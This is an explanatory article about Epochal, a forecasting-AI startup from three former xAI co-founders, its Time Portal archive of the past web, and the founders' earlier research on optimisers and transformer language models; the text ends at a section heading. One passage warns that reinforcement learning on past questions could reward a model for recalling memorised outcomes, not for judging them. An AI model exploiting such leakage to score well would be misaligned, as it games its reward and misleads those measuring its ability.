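# Epochal's founders, its early hires and Guodong Zhang's $100 million

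## What Epochal is and what it announced

Epochal is a startup that wants to build AI that can forecast real events better than people can. Guodong Zhang, Zihang Dai and Manuel Kroiss announced it on 24 November 2026, along with its first product, Time Portal, which lets AI programs search the web as it stood at a chosen moment in the past. The three founded xAI, the company behind the Grok language models and chatbot, with Elon Musk and eight others in 2023. They left in early 2026, after Musk's rocket company SpaceX had absorbed it.

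Zhang is the chief executive. He wrote his doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto on how to train neural networks and later led the first and largest stage of Grok's training. Dai helped create Transformer-XL and XLNet, two influential language models of 2019. Kroiss came from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, where he worked on AlphaStar, a system that reached grandmaster level at the video game StarCraft II. The fullest account of the launch, *xAI联创张国栋戴自航创业，90天搓出互联网时光机* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), lists two more core team members, Alex Bocharoff and Frank Luan, both formerly of xAI.

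### The launch

Epochal introduced itself and Time Portal in separate posts on its website. Its long-term plan is to build a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence, to help people make decisions. Time Portal, a step towards that model, is a practice environment in which a developer sets a past date and an AI program can then search and read only what was online by that date. It produces no forecasts of its own, as 东方财富网's *xAI三名元老创办Epochal押注AI预测 称“超人类水平的预测将重塑几乎所有行业* (2026), a wire story from the Chinese financial agency Cailian Press, pointed out.

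Zhang published his own short manifesto. According to 量子位, he described the team in it as engineers, researchers and product builders who believe in vertical integration (building everything from the raw data to the finished product) and in what a small team with a single goal can do. He also called Time Portal a warm-up project. The company says the project took 90 days and covers more than a trillion web pages from the past thirty years.

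Epochal opened a free, limited test version with the announcement. Developers can try it in a web page or connect their own programs to it, and Epochal supplies software for this in Python and Rust. Larger customers have to contact the company. When 量子位's reporter tried the test version, it accepted only users in the United States. Epochal did not release a forecasting model at the launch, so the launch provided no evidence of how well a model trained this way would forecast.

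### The terms the story needs

A **neural network** is a very large formula with adjustable numbers in it, called weights. A current language model has billions or trillions of them. It converts text into numbers, passes them through many layers of simple arithmetic, and outputs a probability for each word (or piece of a word) that might come next.

**Pre-training** gives the weights most of their content. The training software takes a passage from a huge corpus, hides what follows, and compares the network's probabilities with the actual next word. The penalty, or loss, is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the right word. Take the passage "In May 1997 Garry Kasparov lost a chess match to". If the network gives 2% to "Deep", the first word of "Deep Blue", IBM's chess computer, the loss is about 3.9. If training raises that to 60%, the loss falls to about 0.5. Over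 trillions of words, this process teaches the network grammar, style and an enormous number of facts, including how events turned out.

The **optimiser** is the rule that turns losses into new weights. For every weight, calculus gives a slope: how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew a little. The plainest optimiser moves each weight a small step against its slope:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope

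Better rules also use earlier slopes, or how fast the slope is changing, to choose the size and direction of each step. Because a large training run takes very many steps, a better rule can save a lot of computing time. Zhang worked on such problems in Toronto.

A **transformer** is the neural network design behind today's language models. For each word, it computes how relevant the other words in the context are and mixes in information from them in proportion. A model that predicts the next word can mix in information only from earlier words, so in the chess sentence, "match" can receive information from "Kasparov" and "lost". The original design processed text in fixed-length stretches, a limit that Dai's Transformer-XL overcame.

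An **agent** is a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. For example, it searches the web, opens a page from the results, perhaps runs a command on a computer, and continues until it returns an answer. Developers often train agents further by reinforcement learning, which requires a checker to score the agent's attempts at a task. The agent tries the task many times, and the optimiser adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

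A **forecasting question** is about an event whose outcome nobody knows yet. It has a deadline and a rule for settling it, and the forecaster answers with a probability. A picture of Time Portal in Le Monde Informatique's *Trois cofondateurs de xAI lancent Epochal, une start-up spécialisée dans l’IA prédictive* (2026) shows a question about whether a computer can beat a chess champion, with the date set to 31 December 1995. A precise version might be: "Will a computer win a match against Garry Kasparov by the end of 1997?" Deep Blue did, so the question settles as yes. The Brier score, a common measure of error, squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. A forecast of 10% would score (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81, which is poor, while a forecast of 80% would score 0.04.

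### The argument from hindsight

A current language model's answer to the chess question is worthless as a forecast, because its training data is full of accounts of Kasparov's defeat. Epochal's case starts from this problem. In *Three xAI co-founders launch Epochal to teach AI to predict the future*, published on the day of the launch, Constantin (2026) summarised the company's position: today's models learn from an internet that already shows how things turned out, whereas people have to choose before they know the result. According to 量子位, the founders say that AI has read almost everything but lived through almost nothing.

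The company also holds that the ability to predict the future is the best measure of intelligence, because it requires a deep understanding of the world. It says that because every decision is a prediction, superhuman forecasting would reshape nearly every industry.

The reason to train forecasting agents on the past is mostly speed. Coding models have improved quickly in part because a program can be tested immediately and the result used for reinforcement learning, whereas a forecast may take months or years to settle. *xAI 三杰造了台「互联网时光机」*, an analysis from the Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网), identifies this slow feedback as what has held back forecasting agents. If an agent is placed in December 1995 and makes a forecast about 1997, the forecast can be marked immediately because the outcome is already known. Epochal's slogan for this is "time as the universal verifier", meaning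 that events would check forecasts as an answer key checks mathematics and a test suite checks code.

The analogy holds only in part, because a correct proof stays correct, while a good forecast can look bad when the less likely outcome happens. Suppose the true chance of an event is *q* and the forecaster says *p*. The average Brier score is then *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. Honest, well-judged probabilities therefore score best on average, but a single outcome is weak evidence of a forecast's quality. Training on outcomes needs a great many questions, which makes a thirty-year archive attractive and fits the founders' talk of having AI live through tens of millions of yesterdays.

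A harder problem is that Time Portal can block every web page written after December 1995 but cannot remove what the model learned about Deep Blue in pre-training. 雷峰网 makes the same point with the 2008 financial crisis, where a question meant to test a model's judgement may test its memory instead. The article says Time Portal has not fully solved this. Worse, reinforcement learning on such questions could reward the model for recalling the right answer.

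In principle, a developer could fix this in two ways. It could pre-train a fresh model only on text from before the chosen date, but this is expensive, and the web held little text in the 1990s. Or it could ask only about events after the model's training corpus ends, which avoids the problem but leaves only the most recent part of the thirty-year history usable. The launch coverage does not mention either as Epochal's plan. How much of the archive can serve as training material depends on how Epochal handles this, probably more than on the number of pages.

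The claim that every decision is a prediction also needs some unpacking. In the textbook account, a person choosing among actions should compare their expected values:

value of an action = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome, given the action) × (worth of the outcome)

A forecaster can supply the probabilities in the formula but not the worth of each outcome, which depends on what the person wants. The probabilities are also conditional on the action. A shop deciding whether to raise its prices needs to know what its sales would be either way, but the archive records only what followed the choice it made. Later events therefore test an election forecast much more directly than they test advice. Better forecasting would still improve a decision-support model, but getting from forecasting to decision support takes more than the slogan suggests.

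雷峰网 describes two existing approaches to forecasting. Statistical models such as Google's TimesFM extend regular patterns in past data, and do well on things like sales or electricity demand until a war or a new policy breaks the pattern. Companies such as FutureSearch and Mantic use language-model agents that read news and reports as a human analyst would. In 2026, before Epochal announced itself, Mantic's system became the first to beat every human entrant in an international forecasting contest.

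Tying an agent's tools to a date is not new either. *Measuring temporal effects of agent knowledge by date-controlled tool use* (March 2025) tested language-model agents that used a date-restricted web search to complete the abstracts of scientific papers. Their performance depended on the date setting, although the choice of model and explicit instructions to reason step by step reduced the effect. Keenable, a search company, also sells agents access to historical snapshots of web pages, under the name Time Machine. Epochal mainly adds scale and the ambition to train a frontier model on the result.

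### Dates, and what Epochal has not published

xAI became public on 12 July 2023, the date of the report by Metz and McBride (2023), in *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft*. The encyclopaedia article *XAI (company)* puts the SpaceX acquisition at 2 February 2026. The late-August entry in the table is an inference: it counts 90 days back from the launch, on the assumption that the work on Time Portal ran right up to it.

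| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12 July 2023 | Musk unveils xAI, with Zhang, Dai and Kroiss among its founders | Metz and McBride; 量子位 |
| 2 February 2026 | SpaceX acquires xAI | *XAI (company)* |
| March 2026 | Zhang and Dai leave xAI in the same week; news of Kroiss's departure follows within two weeks | 量子位 |
| Late August 2026 | Latest likely start of the 90-day work on Time Portal | Inferred from the launch date |
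| 24 November 2026 | The founders announce Epochal and open the test version of Time Portal | Constantin |

The launch reports do not cover the roughly five months between the departures and that inferred start. The founders may have set up the company in the spring and spent the summer hiring, or they may have registered it only when work on Time Portal began. Epochal has not published its founding date, headcount or ownership, and the press had not reported any of them by 28 November.

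Epochal's funding is also poorly documented. According to Bloomberg, as summarised in Russian in Коммерсантъ's *Выходцы из xAI Илона Маска запустили ИИ-стартап для предсказания будущего* (2026), Zhang has put in $100 million of his own money, and a company representative declined to discuss funding. Constantin noted that Epochal has not explained how it gathered its trillion pages or whether it has licences for them. These questions may matter as much as who owns the company, because its first product is an archive of other people's writing.

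## Guodong Zhang's research on training neural networks before xAI

Guodong Zhang earned his bachelor's degree in information engineering at Zhejiang University. According to 量子位, he ranked first in his major three years in a row and won the university's most prestigious scholarship. In 2017 he moved to the University of Toronto for a master's degree and then a doctorate. He also interned at Microsoft Research Asia, Google Brain (Google's AI research group, then separate from DeepMind) and DeepMind. Fortune (2023) noted the DeepMind internship on his CV when Musk unveiled xAI.

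The earliest paper listed on Zhang's own web page is *Deformable Convolutional Networks* (2017), an image-recognition paper on which he was one of five equal first authors. In Toronto his supervisor was Roger Grosse, who had helped invent K-FAC, an optimiser that appears in much of Zhang's work. Two of Zhang's co-authors there, Jimmy Ba and Yuhuai (Tony) Wu, later co-founded xAI with him. His 2023 thesis is titled *Deep Learning Dynamics: From Minimization to Games*, according to the bibliography page *Guodong Zhang*. The "games" are training problems in which two or more networks have different objectives. His best-known papers are about minimisation, the ordinary kind of training in which one network reduces one loss.

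In *The future of AI is in good hands*, an interview for the university (Goldberg, 2023), Zhang said he wanted neural networks to train fast, work well on new data and give accurate estimates of their own uncertainty. He worked on uncertainty estimates first.

### Uncertainty from a noisy optimiser

Plain gradient descent measures a step by how far the weights move. This is a poor guide, because some weights hardly affect the network's predictions and others affect them strongly. The natural gradient, which the Japanese mathematician Shun-ichi Amari proposed in the 1990s, measures a step by how much the predictions change. It does so with the Fisher matrix, F. For each training example, the software draws an answer from the network's own predicted probabilities, computes the slope of that answer's log-probability for every weight, and multiplies the slopes together in pairs. F is the average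 of these products. A small change Δ in the weights alters the predictions by about ½ΔᵀFΔ, and the update rule becomes:

new weights = old weights − step size × F⁻¹ × slopes

For example, two weights that do not interact might have Fisher entries of 100 and 1, with both slopes equal to 1 and a step size of 0.1. Plain gradient descent moves each weight by 0.1, which changes the predictions by 0.5 through the first weight and by 0.005 through the second. The natural gradient moves the first weight by only 0.001 and the second by 0.1, so the sensitive weight no longer limits how fast the other can move. Researchers call this kind of rescaling preconditioning.

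The trouble is the size of F. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of F has a trillion entries, and the optimiser has to invert it. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which James Martens and Grosse published in 2015, makes this affordable with two approximations. It ignores interactions between layers. Within a layer, it uses the fact that the slope for each weight is the product of an input *a* and an output slope *g*, and treats *a* and *g* as independent. The layer's Fisher matrix then splits into two small matrices: A, the average of *aa*ᵀ, and S, the average of *gg*ᵀ. Writing G for the layer's slopes, arranged as a grid, the natural gradient is simply

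A⁻¹ G S⁻¹

For the layer above, A and S have a million entries each, so two million numbers replace a trillion.

In *Noisy Natural Gradient as Variational Inference* (2017), Zhang, Sun and colleagues found a second use for the same matrices. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each. If many values of a weight fit the data, the distribution is wide, and the spread of the resulting predictions measures uncertainty. Variational inference approximates this distribution with a simpler one, here a bell curve, chosen to fit the data well without moving too far from a prior, the distribution assumed before training.

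When Zhang and his co-authors applied the natural gradient to this problem, the update for the centre of the bell curve turned out to be almost the same as an ordinary natural-gradient step. The spread came from the Fisher matrix, which the optimiser was estimating anyway. With *N* training examples and a prior variance of *η*, the standard version of the formula is:

variance of the weights = (*N*F + 1/*η*)⁻¹

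In each step, the training software draws a random set of weights from the current bell curve, computes the slopes at those weights, and moves the curve's centre. Suppose *N* is 10,000 and the prior variance is 1. A weight with a Fisher entry of 1 gets noise with a standard deviation of about 0.01, because the data determine it precisely. A weight with an entry of 0.0001 gets noise with a standard deviation of about 0.71. Adding noise scaled this way to Adam, a widely used optimiser, gives "noisy Adam", which treats every weight as independent. Adding it to K-FAC gives "noisy K-FAC", which also captures correlations between weights in the same layer.

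Zhang and colleagues compared noisy K-FAC with noisy Adam and two older Bayesian methods on ten standard regression datasets. Noisy K-FAC had the lowest or equal lowest prediction error on eight. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it reached 85.5% accuracy against 82.4% for ordinary K-FAC when the training used no other protection against overfitting. Noisy K-FAC also shrinks the weights slightly. As a control, they applied the same shrinkage to ordinary K-FAC, which raised its accuracy to only 83.5% and left about two thirds of the gain attributable to the noise. With both image augmentation and batch normalisation (which keeps signals inside the network at a steady scale), the advantage disappeared, with noisy K-FAC at 92.0% and ordinary K-FAC at 92.1%.

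The uncertainty results bear more directly on forecasting. Ordinary K-FAC produced badly calibrated classifiers, whose stated confidence did not match how often they were right. With noisy K-FAC, the two roughly matched. On eight regression datasets, noisy K-FAC's uncertainty estimates were also closer than the older method's to those of a slow, more exact sampling method. But when the team used the network's uncertainty to pick which examples to label next, choosing the most uncertain ones sometimes worked worse than choosing at random. Calibration is also much easier on photographs from a fixed set of classes than on elections or wars, where the world that produced the training data keeps changing.

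Other researchers, led by Mohammad Emtiyaz Khan, found the connection between natural gradients and variational inference at about the same time. A year later, in *Eigenvalue Corrected Noisy Natural Gradient*, Bae, Zhang and Grosse (2018) pointed out that noisy K-FAC's two-matrix form does not accurately capture the variance of individual weights. They added a correction that improved results on regression and classification.

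### Three reasons why shrinking the weights helps

Weight decay multiplies every weight by a number slightly below one at each training step. Engineers had used it for decades, usually explaining that small weights keep a network simple and stop it from memorising its training data. In 2017 Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter showed that this explanation was incomplete. Under plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights using a random batch of examples at each step, weight decay has the same effect as adding a penalty on large weights to the loss. Under Adam, which rescales the gradient for each weight, the two methods differ, and decaying the weights directly gave much better results on new data.

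Shrinking a layer's weights during training helped even when the layer's outputs went through batch normalisation. This was another puzzle, because with batch normalisation, doubling or halving all the layer's weights leaves the network's predictions unchanged. In *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) trained image classifiers with SGD, Adam and K-FAC and found that why shrinking the weights helped depended on the optimiser and the network.

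With SGD or Adam and batch normalisation, weight decay keeps the effective step size larger by limiting the growth of the weights. Only the direction of a normalised layer's weight vector matters, and a step of a given size changes that direction less when the vector is longer. For SGD, the effective step size is roughly the nominal step size divided by the squared length of the vector, so doubling the length cuts the effective step size to about a quarter. In one network trained without decay, growth in the weights cut the effective step size tenfold within 50 passes through the data. Larger effective steps also make training noisier, and earlier work had linked that noise to better performance on new data.

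Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation by training a network without weight decay and, after each pass, rescaling every normalised layer to the length it had in a second network that did use decay. The rescaling could not change the network's predictions at that moment, only the size of later training steps. It removed almost all of the gap in test accuracy between the two networks.

Weight decay helped K-FAC without batch normalisation for a different reason, which was that it made the network's outputs less sensitive to small changes in its inputs. The team proved this for a simplified, purely linear network and then measured it in real ones. In VGG16, a standard image network, weight decay cut a measure of sensitivity from 498 to 51 under K-FAC and from 564 to 142 under SGD. Test accuracy under the same version of K-FAC rose from 83.9% to 89.8%.

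With K-FAC and batch normalisation, weight decay helped because of damping, a constant that practical versions of K-FAC add to the diagonal of the curvature matrix before inverting it. Without damping, very small entries in the matrix would produce enormous steps. As the normalised weights grow, the matrix shrinks with the square of their length, so a tenfold increase in the weights makes it a hundred times smaller. The constant then dominates the matrix, and K-FAC becomes close to plain SGD. Weight decay keeps the weights small and so preserves the curvature information that justifies K-FAC's extra computation.

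The experiments covered only small image datasets, and the team expected that more mechanisms remained to be found. Still, the paper made a good case that the same setting can work differently in different training runs, which matters to anyone who copies settings from one run to another.

### The noisy quadratic model

Engineers speed up training by spreading each batch of examples over many chips. A larger batch gives a more accurate estimate of the slope, so training should need fewer steps. Doubling the batch halves the number of steps up to the critical batch size, beyond which extra chips speed up training less and less. *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2019) examines how this limit depends on the optimiser. Zhang did the work as a student researcher at Google, with co-authors from Google Brain and DeepMind.

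They used a deliberately simple substitute for a neural network, the noisy quadratic model, which Tom Schaul, Martens, Wu and others had used before them. In this model the loss is a bowl, steep in some directions and flat in others, and each direction behaves independently. Let *θ* be the distance from the bottom in one direction and *h* the curvature there:

loss = ½*hθ*²

The true slope is *hθ*. Training measures it with noise of variance *c* for a single example, or *c*/*B* for the average over a batch of *B*. With step size *a* and a random number *ε* of mean 0 and variance 1, one step gives:

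new *θ* = (1 − *ah*)*θ* − *a*√(*c*/*B*) *ε*

Squaring both sides and averaging over the noise gives:

average new *θ*² = (1 − *ah*)² × average old *θ*² + *a*²*c*/*B*

The first term shrinks with every step as long as *ah* lies between 0 and 2, while the second adds the same amount of noise each time. Training settles when the two balance. Call the settled average *V*. Then *V* × [1 − (1 − *ah*)²] = *a*²*c*/*B*. The bracket equals *ah*(2 − *ah*), so *V* = *ac*/(*Bh*(2 − *ah*)), and the loss settles at ½*hV*:

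settled loss = *ac* / (2*B*(2 − *ah*))

With *h* = *c* = 1, *a* = 0.1 and *B* = 1, the floor is 0.1/3.8, or about 0.026. A batch ten times as large (*B* = 10) lowers it tenfold, to about 0.0026.

It does nothing for the speed of the descent. The part of the loss left over from the starting point shrinks by a factor of (1 − *ah*)² per step, and *B* does not appear in that factor. In the direction with *h* = 1 and *a* = 0.1, the starting loss falls tenfold in 11 steps. In a flat direction with *h* = 0.01, the same fall takes 1,151 steps at any batch size. Only a larger step size helps there, but the steep direction limits it, because the weights fly out of the bowl once *ah* exceeds 2. The following figures come from the two formulas, for a bowl with these two directions:

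| Batch size | Step size | Settled loss, steep direction | Steps for a tenfold fall, flat direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.026 | 1,151 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.0026 | 1,151 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.028 | 576 |
| 19 | 1 | 0.026 | 115 |
| 1,900 | 1 | 0.00026 | 115 |

Doubling the batch size and the step size together halves the number of steps and leaves the floor almost unchanged. Returns have begun to diminish by a batch size of 19, which uses 19 times the data per step but cuts the number of steps only tenfold. Increasing the batch size another hundredfold at the same step size saves no steps in the flat direction, and the step size cannot grow much more.

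The model also predicts the effects of other changes to the optimiser. With small batches, momentum, which adds earlier slopes to the current one, has no advantage over a larger step size. With large batches, where noise is no longer the obstacle, it speeds up progress in the flat directions. Preconditioning, which evens out the curvature, also speeds up progress in these directions but amplifies their noise, so it works better with large batches. Averaging the weights over recent steps lowers the floor on the loss, which helps with small batches but not large ones.

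Zhang and colleagues tested these predictions on five network designs, using three image tasks and one language task. They tuned each optimiser separately at each batch size, with 100 or 200 successful trials each time, and counted the steps needed to reach a target. K-FAC had the largest critical batch size in every case. Momentum gave no advantage over plain SGD at small batch sizes but extended the range of useful batch sizes. Weight averaging also behaved as predicted on the two networks they tried. In the simulations, preconditioning saved some steps even at the smallest batch sizes, but in real networks Adam and K-FAC did so only in some cases. The model also leaves out overfitting because it uses fresh data at every step.

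The result was useful because the model runs in seconds, while a careful experiment on real networks can take weeks or months. But the language network in the 2019 experiments was a transformer with only two layers, so on their own they provide little evidence about models of Grok's size.

### Very deep networks without skip connections

Adding layers to a plain network eventually makes it harder to train. The standard remedy, from the ResNet image networks of 2015, is the skip connection, which adds a block's input to its output. ResNets also rely on batch normalisation. There is evidence that a ResNet behaves like a collection of shallower networks, so it was unclear whether a truly deep network could train well. Zhang, Botev and Martens (2022) addressed this problem in *Deep Learning without Shortcuts* while Zhang was with DeepMind.

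They tracked two different inputs through a network before any training. Let *c* now stand for the cosine similarity of the two signals inside the network, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means they point the same way. An activation function is the non-linear function that each layer applies after its weights. ReLU, a common one, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. In a very wide network with ReLUs, two signals that start at *c* = 0 reach about 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two, 0.60 after three and 0.99 after 50. The output is then almost the same whatever the input, which makes the network hard to train.

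A leaky ReLU multiplies negative numbers by a slope *α* instead of removing them. Each layer then changes the similarity by a known formula:

new *c* = *c* + [(1 − *α*)² / (π(1 + *α*²))] × (√(1 − *c*²) − *c* arccos *c*)

With *α* = 0 the activation function is the ordinary ReLU. With *α* = 1 the similarity never changes, but the activation function does nothing and the whole network is equivalent to a single linear operation. The method applies the formula once for each layer and searches for the slope at which unrelated inputs end at a chosen similarity, usually 0.9 or 0.95. It then keeps that slope fixed throughout training. The method builds on an earlier technique by Martens and others that did not work fully with ReLUs and produced networks that overfitted.

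The main test was ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The figures are the percentages of validation images classified correctly after 90 passes through the data, with the result after 180 passes in brackets:

| Layers | Optimiser | Standard ResNet | No skip connections or normalisation, reshaped activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | K-FAC | 76.4 (76.6) | 74.6 (76.0) |
| 50 | SGD | 76.3 (76.6) | 71.0 (72.3) |
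| 101 | K-FAC | 77.8 (77.6) | 74.2 (75.9) |
| 101 | SGD | 77.9 (77.6) | 70.0 (73.8) |

An older way of setting up plain networks, with ordinary ReLUs, reached only 41.6% at 101 layers with SGD, so the reshaped activation added more than 28 percentage points. Plain networks with the reshaped activation still did not match the ResNet. The closest result, 76.0% against 76.6%, required both K-FAC and twice the usual training time. When Zhang and colleagues removed only the normalisation and kept a weighted skip connection, their network matched the ResNet, and with longer training at 101 layers it scored 78.4% to the ResNet's 77.6%.

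The optimiser mattered much more here than in ResNets. SGD eventually caught up with K-FAC on the 50-layer plain network, but needed just over twice as many passes. Zhang and his co-authors suggested that removing skip connections makes the loss's curvature less favourable, which is when preconditioning should help most.

### What optimisers for large models kept

Today's transformers still have skip connections and normalisation layers, so the 2022 method did not change the standard design. K-FAC is no longer central either, but the idea behind it still is. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (Dang, Wen and Malladi, 2026) compared five current optimisers for pre-training language models: Adam, Lion, Muon, Shampoo and SOAP. Shampoo, which dates from 2018, multiplies a layer's slopes by a matrix on each side, much as K-FAC does, but builds both matrices from the slopes alone. SOAP combines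 Shampoo with Adam. Muon adjusts the whole grid of slopes so that its main directions have roughly equal strength. All five produce a single set of weights with no bell curve around it, so they do not provide the uncertainty estimates of Zhang's first Toronto paper.

Weight decay has lasted better. Dang and colleagues applied it in the literal form that Loshchilov and Hutter recommended and Zhang's experiments supported. They also tried HyperBall, a newer method that holds the length of each weight matrix constant. It resembles Zhang's rescaling experiment because it controls the size of the weights directly rather than through decay.

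They relied most heavily on the noisy quadratic model. In their main experiment they trained a small language model on about 1.7 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and retuned every optimiser at each batch size. SOAP was best with batches of 128,000 to one million tokens. At two million it fell to third, with an average loss 0.021 higher than Shampoo's, which is equivalent to giving the right token about 2% less probability. To explain such reversals, they used Zhang's quadratic model to prove that plain SGD can beat a fully preconditioned method at a batch size of 1 and lose to it at a very large one, even with ideal tuning. This goes further than the 2019 finding, because preconditioning had helped a little at every batch size in Zhang's simulations.

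A simple rule for step sizes has held up less well. In the 2019 model, the best step size for SGD rises in proportion to the batch size, up to the critical batch size. Dang and her co-authors tested 216 rules for adjusting a combination of Muon and Adam in language-model training. The best one left the step sizes alone and raised Muon's weight decay in proportion to the batch size. On an image task, the best rule raised the step sizes with the square root of the batch size. The quadratic model could explain this, because in it an optimiser like Muon needs a different adjustment in directions with high curvature and little noise than in flat, noisy ones.

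The researchers also looked for this effect inside the language model. They raised the batch size sixteenfold partway through training, which made the loss worse than in a run that kept the small batch. They then kept small-batch updates in only the 768 steepest of about 85 million directions. For most of the run, this removed between 35% and 59.5% of the added loss, while doing the same in 768 random directions changed it by at most 3%. The effect vanished late in training, when the step size was falling. Even so, the central idea of Zhang's 2019 paper, that a few steep directions constrain progress in all the others, holds up well in language-model training.

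### Did AI laboratories use his research?

Zhang told Goldberg in their June 2023 interview that his work with the noisy quadratic model "has already been used by many big industrial labs" to train their latest models, and he named Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. The University of Toronto's *New PhD graduate Guodong Zhang hopes to lead the next generation* carries the same interview, so it is not a second source. The introduction to both versions lists Google Brain, DeepMind and OpenAI as users of his research, but not Anthropic. Neither version includes the name of a model, a laboratory document or a person who could confirm his claim.

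The claim is most plausible for Google's two laboratories. Six of Zhang's co-authors on the 2019 and 2022 papers, including Martens, worked at DeepMind or Google Brain, and Zhang spent time at both. Researchers there therefore knew the work, but this doesn't show that it shaped the training of a particular model.

OpenAI had its own method for choosing batch sizes seven months before Zhang's paper appeared. In December 2018, Sam McCandlish, Jared Kaplan, Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Dota team published *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, which used measurements of gradient noise to predict the critical batch size. Zhang's paper cites it. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei later helped found Anthropic, so Anthropic had people who knew the method from its founding in 2021. Both companies may also have used Zhang's work, particularly to compare optimisers, because the OpenAI paper's method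 did not settle how they compare.

This kind of use would be hard to trace from outside, because an engineer could reason with the noisy quadratic model to choose a batch size or rule out an experiment without leaving any sign in the finished model. A technical report that credited the 2019 paper for such a choice would confirm Zhang's statement. Without one, the statement is credible but unconfirmed. Dang and colleagues provide firmer evidence of influence, though on academic research into language-model training and not on a commercial model.

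## Zihang Dai's research on language models before xAI

Zihang Dai worked on how to design neural networks and what task to train them on, while Zhang mostly studied how to train them. According to 量子位, Dai studied computer science at Tsinghua University, earned a master's degree and a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, and joined Google Brain after finishing in 2020. His 2019 papers already list Google as a second affiliation.

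Dai shares the main credit for his three best-known language papers with Zhilin Yang, who was also at Carnegie Mellon. Footnotes in all three call them equal contributors. They rolled dice to decide the order of their names on *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2017), and Yang was listed first. They swapped places for *Transformer-XL* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2019) and swapped back for *XLNet* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2019), so the order doesn't show who did more. Yang later founded Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models.

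At Google, Dai also worked on images and on reducing the computation transformers need. His page on the bibliography site dblp lists papers with Google colleagues up to 2023, the year he helped found xAI. He was a middle author on several, including one on SimVLM, a model trained on images and text together.

### The softmax bottleneck

A language model condenses the text so far into a vector **h**, a list of *d* numbers. It also has a vector **w** of the same length for every word in its vocabulary. To get a word's score, it multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, written **h**·**w**. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

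probability of a word = exp(**h**·**w**) / sum of exp(**h**·**w**) over all words

Yang and colleagues asked whether this formula can express every pattern of probabilities that language needs. A small example shows how it can fail. Suppose *d* is 1, so that each word has a single number, and the only possible words after "The coin landed on" are "heads" at −1, "edge" at 0 and "tails" at 1. Whatever the value of **h**, the formula makes the probability of "edge" the geometric mean of the other two. If heads and tails are equally likely, edge must be just as likely, so the model cannot give heads and tails 49.5% each and edge 1%.

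Using more numbers per word loosens the constraint but doesn't remove it. The true log-probabilities can be arranged in a table with a row for every context and a column for every word. The table's rank is the number of independent patterns needed to build all its rows. Yang and colleagues proved that if *d*, the number of numbers per word, is smaller than the rank minus one, the model must get the probabilities wrong in at least one context, however good the rest of the network is. At the time, *d* was usually a few hundred, while vocabularies had up to about 100,000 words. The researchers could not prove that natural language has a high rank, but argued that it probably does because the likely next words depend so heavily on context.

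To address this, they computed several softmaxes and took a weighted average of the results. In the coin example, one softmax can put 99% on heads and another 99% on tails. Averaging them gives heads and tails about 49.5% each and leaves 1% for edge. Averaging the vectors before a single softmax would not help, because the result is another vector with the same limit.

Language models are usually measured by perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average loss. A perplexity of 50 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely words. On Penn Treebank, a small standard test, the mixture lowered the perplexity of a strong existing model from 57.3 to 54.4, with slightly fewer weights. When both models could also adapt to the test text as they processed it, the mixture lowered perplexity from 51.1 to 47.7. On a far larger dataset, it beat a simpler baseline by more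 than 5.6 points. The theorem led to further work, including *Sigsoftmax* (2018), which re-examined the bottleneck.

### Transformer-XL and the fixed context window

The 2017 paper used recurrent networks, which process a text one word at a time and pass a running summary forward. Transformers compare each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. In 2018 Rami Al-Rfou and others limited the comparisons by cutting their training text into segments of a few hundred characters and training on each separately.

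This caused two problems. The network could not learn any connection longer than a segment, and the cuts often fell in the middle of a sentence. If a cut falls just before "Deep" in "In May 1997 Garry Kasparov lost a chess match to Deep Blue", the network has to predict "Deep" with no context, although the words that point to it are in the previous segment. Dai and colleagues call this context fragmentation.

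Testing was also wasteful because the software recomputed everything in the window for each new prediction. It moved the window forward one token at a time to give each prediction as much context as possible.

Transformer-XL goes through the segments in order and stores its work on the previous one. Each layer of a transformer computes a state for every token, a list of numbers that represents the token in its context. When layer 5 processes a new segment, it uses layer 4's states for that segment together with the stored layer 4 states from the segment before:

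input to layer *n* = stored states of layer *n* − 1 (previous segment) + new states of layer *n* − 1 (current segment)

Here the plus sign means the two sequences are joined end to end. Only the current segment's tokens get new states. During training, the stored states are treated as fixed. The model learns to use them, but the optimiser does not calculate how a change in the weights would have altered them, which limits the extra computation.

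The stored states also carry information from further back. Layer 4's states for the previous segment drew on layer 3's states for the segment before that, and so on down to the words themselves. Each layer therefore adds one segment to the possible reach:

maximum reach = number of layers × segment length

For a model with 16 layers and segments of 384 tokens, this gives 16 × 384 = 6,144 tokens before the start of the current segment. Stacking layers has a similar effect in any transformer with a limited window. *Introduction to Transformers* (2023), a textbook-style survey, shows that two layers with a window of *n* tokens can together cover 2*n* − 1 tokens.

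The reach is an upper limit, and the model made good use of a much shorter context. Dai and colleagues measured how far back extra context still noticeably improved predictions on the hardest tenth of the examples. Their model benefited from about 900 words of context, compared with 500 for the best recurrent network of the same size. A smaller version benefited from 700 words, compared with 128 for a plain transformer of that size. Information from thousands of tokens back has to pass through many layers and probably fades as it does.

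### Why stored states need relative positions

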